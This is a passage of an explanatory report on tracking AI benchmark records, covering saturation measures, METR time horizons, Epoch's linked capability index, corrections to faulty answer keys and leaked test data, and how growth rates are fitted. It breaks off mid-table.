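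Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers with Code, the website of volunteer-run leaderboards, and covered 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Only about half had results from three or more dates. To compare the shapes of the record curves, they selected those with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. They then sorted the curves with a self-organising map, a kind of neural network that groups similar items.

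| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little or none | 378 | 35% |
| Little growth, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The study ended in 2022, before most of today's systems existed, and the table omits benchmarks that systems solved in fewer than five steps. Still, more than a fifth of the curves rose sharply after a long flat stretch, which is a good reason to keep using a suite on which scores are low and have stopped rising.

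To compare benchmarks with different units, Ott and colleagues expressed each record as a share of the total rise so far:

r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A),

where *R_i* is the new record, *R_(i−1)* the previous one, *A* the first result and *M* the latest. On ARC-AGI-2, the best-known score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. The rise to 54% by December 2025 was 55% of that total, and the rise from 84.6% to 95.8% was 12%. The measure shows when the progress happened, but it can't show how close a suite is to its ceiling, because it treats the latest record as the top of the scale. The researchers chose this method because nobody had worked out realistic ceilings for thousands of benchmarks.

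Akhtar and colleagues, whose test for tied scores appeared in the previous section, defined saturation by two conditions. The top systems must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. They measured how tightly the top five systems cluster with a saturation index,

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

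Here *s₁* and *s₅* are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread apart. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.9 very high saturation and values from 0.3 to 0.7 moderate.

On ARC-AGI-1, ten systems share the top score of 98.5%, so the index is 1. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score is 95.8% and the fifth-best is at least 93%, so the index is at least 0.92. This depends on the researchers' square-root adjustment to the number of tasks. If all 120 tasks are counted, the index could be as low as 0.41, or "moderate". When the researchers made the same change for all their benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than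 for declaring one saturated.

It also doesn't test the second condition. Like Ott and colleagues, Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five systems tied at 30% would get an index of 1. Someone still has to look at the failed tasks and judge whether a better system could solve them.

The researchers started with 190 benchmarks that major AI developers had used in 61 reports between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that were in sustained use and had clear rules and current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for a final set of 60. Of these, 29 were saturated. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks and less common among those put together by experts.

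Keeping the test data private made little difference, which is surprising because many designers hide test questions to keep a benchmark useful for longer. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even finding none of the four saturated would not have shown that privacy helps, since there would be about a 7% chance of that result if private benchmarks became saturated at the same rate as the whole set. Hiding the questions makes it harder for a system to score well by memorising answers, but it can't stop scores from rising when systems really improve.

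### How the useful benchmarks change

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. For five of the benchmarks, he fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to the running maximum. He chose between them by the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter.

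| Benchmark | Subject | Points on the curve | Best-fitting curve | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10 | Straight line | none |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9 | Straight line | none |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 8 | Logistic | 92% |

These results show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from a record curve. No system can score 104% on HumanEval, and a straight line must eventually pass 100%. On MMLU, the AIC was 25.9 for the logistic curve and 27.0 for the straight line, too small a gap to rule out either. An S-shaped curve did clearly better only on GPQA Diamond, with an AIC of 16.7 against 29.6 for the straight line. Each S-shaped curve had four parameters and at most ten points to fit, and the points on a running maximum are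 not independent, since each depends on all the results before it.

Krakauer measured a benchmark's usefulness at a given time by the standard deviation of scores among models released around then. As this approaches zero, the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. He describes the result as a moving battery of tests, because the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing. Developers no longer reported scores on older tests such as HellaSwag for their latest models, and many newer tests did not exist when the early models came out. Only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. MMLU had scores for 77% of the models, but SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software bugs, had scores for only 21%.

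To continue a series after a benchmark stops being useful, researchers have to start again on a new scale, add tasks to the suite and retest old systems, or use systems tested on more than one suite to put all the scores on one scale.

### Restarting on a new scale

Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index in numbered versions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September 2026, but 50 on a later version. By late November, OpenAI was using version 5.0.1 in its charts for GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the leading models were then tied at 62 if Fable 5.2 ran at "xhigh" effort. A chart joining the 66 to the 62 would seem to show AI getting worse over the autumn, but the index had become harder in that time.

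Subtracting 16 points from every old score would not solve the problem, because the new version may stretch the scale as well as shift it. Suppose that another model, invented for this example, scored 56 on the old version and 35 on the new one. The gap between it and Fable 5.1 would have grown from 10 points to 15, and subtracting 16 would put it at 40 instead of 35. Two models tested on both versions would be enough to calculate a straight-line conversion, but checking it would take a third. The conversion may not work, because replacing coding tasks with science tasks, for example, would help some models and hurt others.

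A chart of a restarted index should show the old and new versions as separate lines. The new line should include several earlier record holders, retested on the new version. Otherwise, it begins with a cluster of current models and takes months to show any trend. Losing the earlier history hardly matters to a customer choosing a model to buy this month, but it is the main drawback of restarting for someone measuring progress over years.

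### Extending the suite and retesting old systems

METR kept the time horizon as its measure and added harder tasks. The tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR replaced that suite with a larger one, which it called TH1.1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the changes:

| | Original suite | TH1.1 |
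|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Models with an estimate | 33 | 14 |

The suite grew by 34%, and the number of long tasks more than doubled, which made the horizons of recent models more precise.

METR did not retest the other 19 models. Some were no longer available to the public, and others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed large changes to the harness. METR also left out models that were far behind the best at release and unlikely to affect the trend. Omitting these weaker models has little effect on a frontier series, but a former record holder that nobody can run any more leaves a gap in it.

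Filling such a gap with the old estimate can distort the growth trend. When METR changed suites, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for GPT-4 fell by 57%, making the ratio between them 3.6 times as large. If METR had kept GPT-4's old estimate, the ratio would have become only 1.55 times as large. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, so neither change was surprising on its own, but their combined effect on growth was large. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also moved to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but found that this explained relatively little. An old estimate that has to appear in a chart should be marked differently and left out of the fitted trend.

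The larger suite was soon too easy as well. METR published it on 29 January. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and its interval was 5 to 66 hours.

METR published its next update, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to the technology news site The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on tasks that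 required judgement.

A working week is roughly 40 hours, and METR had considered its previous suite unreliable beyond 16 hours. Measuring how long people take on week-long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If three people each spend 40 hours on one task, they use 120 hours, enough for all three to each attempt 20 two-hour tasks. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates, and METR's post has an appendix on estimating difficulty and collecting human times.

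Errors in such estimates directly affect the horizon. If the builders estimate every long task at twice its true length, a system whose 50% point lies among those tasks would get a horizon about twice as long as it should. The horizons of early systems would hardly change, because they depend on short tasks with measured times. Progress would therefore look faster than it was, and drawing more tasks from the same set would not reveal the error.

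Kinniment and colleagues also present an index called MCI, which has its own statistical model. It gives METR a second way to summarise capability, besides task length.

### Linking suites through shared systems

To build its Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI compares the difficulty of benchmarks wherever the same models have taken more than one of them, so a system gets a higher rating for doing well on harder tests. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its basic form,

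p = σ(k · (θ − d)).

Here *p* is the system's score on a benchmark, *θ* (theta) is the system's ability, and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. When θ equals d, the system scores 50%. The slope, *k*, is how quickly scores rise with ability. Each system has one ability value for all benchmarks, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope.

In this invented example, system A is the oldest and C the newest. Nobody ran C on benchmark X, because B had already almost reached the ceiling.

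| System | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| B | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| C | not tested | 81.8% |

To solve for the abilities by hand, convert each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k · (θ − d).

The log-odds on X are 1 for A and 3 for B, and on Y they are −3 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C. This example sets A's ability to 130 and B's to 150, the values that Epoch assigns to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

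For benchmark X, the two equations are 1 = k(130 − d) and 3 = k(150 − d). Subtracting the first from the second gives 2 = 20k, so k = 0.1 and d = 120.

For benchmark Y, the equations are −3 = k(130 − d) and 0 = k(150 − d). The second gives d = 150, and the first then gives k = 0.15.

C's score on Y gives 1.5 = 0.15(θ − 150), so C's ability is 160. The model also predicts C's missing score on X, where its log-odds would be 0.1 × (160 − 120) = 4, or 98.2%. C is only about 3 percentage points better than B on the old benchmark but 32 points better on the new one. The linked scale shows this lead, which is barely visible on the old benchmark.

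The solution requires that A and B both took both benchmarks. If A had not taken Y, only B would link the two benchmarks, and two scores on Y would have to determine three unknowns, which are Y's difficulty, Y's slope and C's ability. C would still rank above B, but its lead could be any size, depending on the slope.

### Why the scale needs two anchors

The scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale, so Epoch AI has to fix two values. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave each difference θ − d unchanged, so the predicted scores would stay the same. They would also stay the same if the abilities and difficulties were doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI's choice of 130 and 150 sets the position of the scale and the size of a point.

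For this reason, a rating of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a rating of 130. If A were set to 0 and B to 1, C would be 1.5. Whichever anchors are used, C's lead over B is half as large as B's lead over A. Even this comparison assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape, since a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

Mistakes in old scores can also affect new records. If benchmark Y has 100 tasks, A solved about five of them. C's ability would be 158.4 if A had solved two fewer, because the slope of Y would be steeper, and 161.4 if A had solved two more. In this example, a few lucky answers from the oldest system can move the newest one by about 3 points. The real index uses many more models and benchmarks, so a single score has much less influence, but systems above 150 are still outside the range between the anchors.

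When there are more scores than unknowns, the equations usually have no exact solution. Suppose someone later ran C on X and it scored 97.0% instead of the predicted 98.2%. That score alone would put C at about 155, five points below the estimate from Y. But if the slopes and difficulties stay fixed and C's ability is chosen to minimise the squared errors in the scores, C stays almost exactly at 160, because its predicted score on X hardly changes with ability near the ceiling. A saturated benchmark therefore has little influence on the result, so old benchmarks can stay in the index to connect early models while harder ones separate the new models.

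The links still need maintenance. If developers test new models only on new benchmarks, the connection to earlier years depends on a shrinking number of models tested on both old and new ones. Errors can also add up across links. If four links each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the comparison between the two ends has a standard error of 4 points. Adding benchmarks or models can change old ratings too, because all the ratings are fitted together. One edition of Epoch AI's overview counts 41 benchmarks and another counts 59, so a published ECI score should include the date of its edition.

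### Whether one number can describe ability

Under the ECI's model, a system with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This can fail when systems specialise. Suppose system C also takes a programming benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and scores 50%. That score implies an ability of 150, while its score on Y implies 160. A compromise estimate of 155 would hide C's weakness in programming and its strength on Y, because it predicts scores of 62% and 68% when the actual scores are 50% and 82%.

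Something similar happened with GPT-6 Astra. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the overall index with versions that use only mathematics or only software benchmarks.

| | Overall ECI | Mathematics ECI | Software ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra set a record in mathematics and led the overall index by 2 points, but was 3 points behind Fable 5.1 on software. The overall leader therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes. These figures have no margins of error, and the previous section showed that gaps of 2 or 3 points can be uncertain, so the software result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Comparing two models within one column is safer than comparing Astra's 170 with its 164, because those two figures come from separate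 fits.

Krakauer tested the assumption more broadly with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks in his curve-fitting table, this sum explained 90% of the variation. He notes that the equivalent figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40–60%.

Much of that agreement arises because models improved at everything over time, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years even if they require unrelated skills. The correlation supports using one number to show that the models of 2025 were better than those of 2023, but it gives weaker support for ranking two models from the same month. Krakauer therefore repeated the analysis within shorter periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

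| Period | Models | Variation explained by one number |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall after early 2024 to specialisation, as models trained for long chains of reasoning improved most in subjects such as competition mathematics. But the drop to 64% rests on only four models, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a second kind of ability. With four models, one number must explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Saturation could also have caused part of the fall. When models are close to the ceiling, the small differences between them are mostly noise, and noise on one benchmark doesn't correlate with noise on another.

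Even a high percentage would not show that models have one underlying ability. Two benchmarks can rise together because developers train for both, or because the same training data helps with both. If developers began to concentrate on one field, the correlation could weaken without any change in the benchmarks. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software would show such a split earlier than the combined index, which is a good reason to plot the separate fields next to the total in a linked series.

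## Correcting a record after publication

A published best-known score can turn out to be wrong. Some of the tasks may be faulty, or the answers may have been in the system's training data. Testers also revise their scoring rules and find mistakes in their statistics, and when scores are linked on a common scale, new results can change old ones.

### Wrong answer keys

In 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems and gives the number of changes in each part.

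| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

When the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure. If a share *e* of the tasks have this fault and a system can really solve a share *a* of the tasks, its score is about

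s = a · (1 − e).

With e = 1/3, the share that the May review flagged, the scores come out as follows.

| Tasks the system can really solve | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 33% | 53% | 63% | 67% |

A perfect system would score 67%. Scores would level off there, and anyone who trusted the answer key would conclude that the models had reached their limit. Something like this probably happened with FrontierMath. In 2025, Epoch guessed that the models of the time could together solve at most about 70% of the problems, and it attributed only 10 of the remaining 30 percentage points to errors. Faulty problems may have accounted for most of the 30. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version.

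Repairing the tasks may not explain the whole rise in a score. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a digital agency, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the new one. The Decoder puts the new score at about 75%. The old score was 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. If GPT-5.5 had solved the same 17 again and all 12 repaired problems, it would have solved 29 of the 41 that remained, or 71%. Both reported scores on the new Tier 4 are slightly higher, so the model probably also solved one or two problems it had failed before, through luck or different settings.

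A series that mixes scores from the two versions can overstate progress. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 original problems in March 2026, or 38%, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set in September, an apparent gain of 60 points. GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored between 44% and 73% on the corrected set, depending on how many of the repaired problems it could solve, so the gain on the same set was between 25 and 54 points.

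When Epoch ran a selection of notable older models on the new version, their scores rose and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Other corrections may change rankings more, because flawed questions can promote weaker models and penalise better ones, as Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* points out.

Suites of very hard questions are especially prone to bad answer keys if their builders keep only the questions that current models get wrong. If 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950, the builders will keep 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, because the model's answers will rarely match the wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys then rises from 5% to about 21%.

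Humanity's Last Exam, which its builders filtered in this way, has a similar problem. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* attributes the doubtful answers to the incentives behind the question set. It also notes that reviewers did not have to check a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. The paper presents a smaller set of validated questions, assembled with the help of human experts and AI tools.

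### Tests that reject correct code

On SWE-bench Verified, a system solves a task if its bug fix passes hidden software tests. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

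In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One task described a single repair to a mathematics library, but its tests came from a code change that made three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

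The 82 tasks make up 16% of the suite. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI had picked ones that a model often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the error rate. If no system could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score of 80.9%.

Anthropic later exceeded that ceiling with a score of 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, so its model must have passed around 50 of the 82. A system can pass such a task by guessing what the hidden tests require or by remembering the original fix.

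### Leaked answers

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, which AI companies use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from a later release of the software.

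OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different prompts. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of it, for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this raised their scores. The effect probably differs from model to model, so nobody can simply subtract it from the old scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the suite and recommended another one, SWE-bench Pro.

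Evaluators can fix a leak in the test environment and repeat the old runs, but they can't make a model unlearn its training data for a retest. The history of a software project contains the human solution to each old bug, so Epoch deletes all history after the date of the bug report before a model starts. It also cuts off network access.

SWE-bench Pro had problems too. Model scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which software flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the suite. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the suite.

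A model had already scored 80.3%, but the highest possible score would be 66% if nobody could pass those 249 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 of the tasks that the engineers called broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. This was the engineers' most frequent diagnosis for 9.4% of the suite's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

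The effects of overly strict and overly lenient tests partly cancel out in the score. An audit that looks only at failures will miss the lenient tests, so correcting only the faults it finds can raise scores but never lower them. A fairer audit would also check a random sample of successes.

### A revised score at the bottom of the scale

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its suite of interactive games, has two versions that give different best scores at launch. The March version gives 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision gives 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were released before the suite.

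Scores this low are very sensitive to how they are calculated. For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. With a baseline of 12 actions, the same performance would score 1.44%.

Raising every baseline by 16% would therefore turn 0.37% into 0.50%. But it would raise all systems' scores in the same proportion, and Gemini would still lead. For the lead to change, the revision must have affected some levels or some systems more than others. A chart showing the first record at 0.37% and the next one on the revised scale would count part of the revision as progress. However, a difference of 0.13 points hardly matters now that scores on the suite have reached 100%.

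### A mistake in the statistics

When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page of time horizons on 20 February 2026, it estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation penalty and recalculated the horizon from the same runs. The estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Such a penalty can lengthen a horizon by making the fitted curve too flat, so that it falls to 50% at a longer task length. A system that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 12.7 hours if the slope of its curve, β, is 0.60. If the penalty lowers β to 0.56, the horizon becomes 15.2 hours. An early system that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks has a one-hour horizon at either slope. This fits METR's correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed early ones less.

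The 2.5-hour drop was small compared with either interval. But those intervals cover chance in the choice of tasks, not a mistake in the formula. The mistake had inflated the recent horizons together, so testing more models with the same code would not have revealed it.

### When a linked scale moves

On a linked scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), old scores can change without anyone having made a mistake, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. In one edition of its table, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with 155.6 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.7. In the September 2026 edition, Opus 4.6 has 154.98 points and GPT-5.2 Pro has 155.07, and Opus is no longer listed as a record-holder.

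In a simplified example, models P and Q are both tested on one benchmark, then P on a second and Q on a third. Each model's rating is the average of the ability estimates from its two results.

| | Shared benchmark | Other benchmark | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 154.4 | 155.0 | 154.7 |
| Q, at first | 155.0 | 156.2 | 155.6 |
| Q, after re-estimation | 155.0 | 154.2 | 154.6 |

Between the two estimates for Q, newer models were tested on the third benchmark, and their results showed that it was 2 points easier than it had seemed. Q's good result there now counts for less, so P takes the lead, although nobody retested either model.

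Neither edition of Epoch's table gave a good reason to prefer one of the two real models. In September, their 90% intervals overlapped, at 153.30–156.55 for Opus 4.6 and 153.04–157.24 for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI also released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day Opus 4.6 came out, and it scores 156.22 in that edition. Epoch's list appears to keep only the best model from each day, so Opus would have missed the list even with a slightly higher score than GPT-5.2 Pro.

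Re-estimation can change the size of a record as well as its holder. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, while the September table lists it at 153.06. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in both, so Gemini's lead over it shrank by almost a quarter. The interval around the estimate also narrowed, from about 7 points to about 4.

Epoch's capability index (ECI) has also changed its rules. It used to rate a model's different settings separately and now takes the strongest result across all of them, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. So a statement such as "Opus 4.6 set a record on the ECI" can be true for one edition of the index but not another.

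### Versions, logs and reviews

A suite's name alone is not enough to identify a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that people may run different versions of a benchmark under the same name, and that some benchmarks have no version numbers. Epoch numbers its own version of SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it upgraded the harness and token limits, called the result 2.0.0 and reran key models. Their scores rose significantly, so Epoch now leaves results from before the upgrade out of its main chart. It did not expect the next three changes to affect scores, and numbered them 2.0.1, 2.0.2 and 2.0.3.

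A change log should give the date of each correction, the reason for it, and the old and new values. METR's entry for 3 March 2026, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", gives the reason but not the size of the change. METR does let readers switch between its original suite and the larger one, and Epoch AI has kept the first version of FrontierMath online. Epoch also publishes logs of its runs and has planned to link each run to the exact version of the code it used.

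The simplest way to keep withdrawn values is to store each score with the edition it comes from. If *s_i(v)* is the score of system *i* in edition *v*, the best-known score becomes

F(t, v) = max { s_i(v) : t_i ≤ t }.

Within one edition, F still can't fall over time, but it can rise or fall from one edition to the next. A chart can show both the latest edition and the scores as people saw them at the time. Economists keep successive estimates of national income so that they can do the same. If a chart combined old scores from one edition with new scores from another, some of the change it showed could come from revisions rather than progress.

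Rerunning old systems is the best way to continue a series on a corrected suite. Where that is impossible, the series' maintainers can at least calculate how much a score could have changed. Epoch leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. If a model solved all the other tasks and none of these, leaving them out would raise its score by 3.2 points. The real effect is much smaller, and GPT-5 Mini's two scores were 59.9% and 59.8%.

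Epoch AI also publishes Benchmark Reviews, in which it examines a suite's tasks and judges what a score means. In its review of OSWorld, a suite of computer-desktop tasks, it found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it considers normal for benchmarks. About 15% of the tasks needed only a text terminal, and in another 30% a system could replace much of the mouse work with scripts. Even if the faulty tasks were corrected, then, the score would only partly measure how well a system uses a desktop.

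Reviews can also need revision. An earlier Epoch AI review called the error rate of SWE-bench Verified "relatively low", but in September 2026, after OpenAI's audit, Epoch rated the suite "Flawed".

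## Measuring how fast the best score rises

The usual measure of speed is the slope of a straight line fitted to the records in a frontier series. Fitting the line means choosing a scale for the scores, which results to include, a start date, and whether one line is enough. Published speeds for AI progress often differ because of these choices rather than disagreement about the results.

### The scale

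Plain percentages are a poor scale for a long series because scores flatten near 100%. The best-known score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 84.6% in nine months and then to 95.8% in the next nine. The table compares the two periods on three scales, where *p* is the score as a fraction.

| Scale | First nine months | Next nine months | Second period's speed relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
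| Percentage points | 81.6 | 11.2 | 14% |
| Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) | 5.18 | 1.42 | 27% |
| Fall in ln(1 − p), the logarithm of the share failed | 1.84 | 1.30 | 71% |

Log-odds are usually the best choice for a single suite. If ability grows steadily and success follows the S-shaped curve described earlier, the log-odds rise in a straight line. But they magnify the effect of luck on scores near 0% or 100%. Going from 114 to 115 solved puzzles out of 120 raises the log-odds nearly six times as much as going from 60 to 61, and a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds.

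The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies a similar S-shaped curve to many benchmarks at once, so its points can go straight into a linear fit. Time horizons need a logarithm. If *h* is the horizon and *t* the date, the line is

log₂ h = a + b · t,

and the doubling time is 1/b.

### A line through Epoch's records

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The estimate is the slope of a line that Epoch fitted by ordinary least squares to the scores of the 13 models that set records between OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

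A simpler method uses only the first and last records. o1-mini scored 136.64 on 12 September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 on 9 June 2026. That is a gain of 25.84 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. The fitted slope is 14.2 before rounding. The two-record figure is higher because o1-mini is 0.7 points below the fitted line and Fable 5 is 0.5 points above it.

The next table repeats both calculations with different data.

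| Data | End to end, points a year | Fitted line, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 records | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Without o1-mini | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| With an extra point of 162.48 on 1 September 2026 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| With GPT-6 Astra at 166 on 3 September 2026 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| With Astra and an invented record of 174 on 19 November 2026 | 17.1 | 15.4 |
| Only the eight records from GPT-5 onwards | 14.9 | 16.7 |

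Leaving out o1-mini lowers the end-to-end speed by 1.5 points a year but the fitted speed by only 0.3, because the other records still constrain the fitted line.

The third row takes into account the twelve weeks after Fable 5 in which no model set a record. A fit to records alone leaves out such a pause, however long it lasts. The frontier's average rise, measured from end to end, was 13.1 points a year as of 1 September and 14.9 two days later, when OpenAI released Astra. A speed calculated on the day of a new record therefore tends to be high.

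Astra's 166 is a rounded score from a later edition of the index, so the fourth row mixes editions slightly. It makes little difference, because Astra is less than a point above the old line. The invented 174, an example of one very strong result, would add more than a point a year to the fitted slope and more than two to the end-to-end figure. It would still fall just inside the 90% band that Epoch projected for a new record at that date.

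iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14. OpenAI's figure is probably higher mainly because it starts later. Epoch's own records give 16.7 points a year from August 2025, when GPT-5 came out (last row).

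### Why the error bars are usually too small

The textbook formula gives the slope of 14.2 a standard error of 0.6 and a 90% interval of about 13.1 to 15.3. The formula assumes that the points' errors are independent, which is not true of records.

The usual test of whether a slope differs from zero is meaningless for a line fitted to record scores, because one lucky record affects which later systems enter the series, and luck alone is enough to make the line slope upwards.

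The points also share errors, because Epoch estimates all the scores together. If the scale were stretched by 10% above GPT-5's score of 150, all seven later records would move up together, and the fitted slope would rise from 14.2 to 14.9. That increase of 0.7 is larger than the textbook standard error, but the fit would look almost as good, because the typical distance between the points and the line would grow only from 1.2 to 1.3 points.

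Some charts make the problem worse by fitting a line to the best-known score on every day. For the period from o1-mini to Fable 5, this would give more than 600 points instead of 13. The textbook standard error would shrink about sevenfold, even though the extra points only repeat the same records.

Epoch AI refits the line to each of 500 resamples of the benchmark data and reports the middle 90% of the slopes, rather than relying on the textbook formula. This range reflects errors that shift many models' scores together, but not a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as developers training models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

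### METR's doubling times

METR published doubling times for three start dates in January 2026, on both its old suite and the larger TH1.1.

| Start of the fit | Old suite | TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
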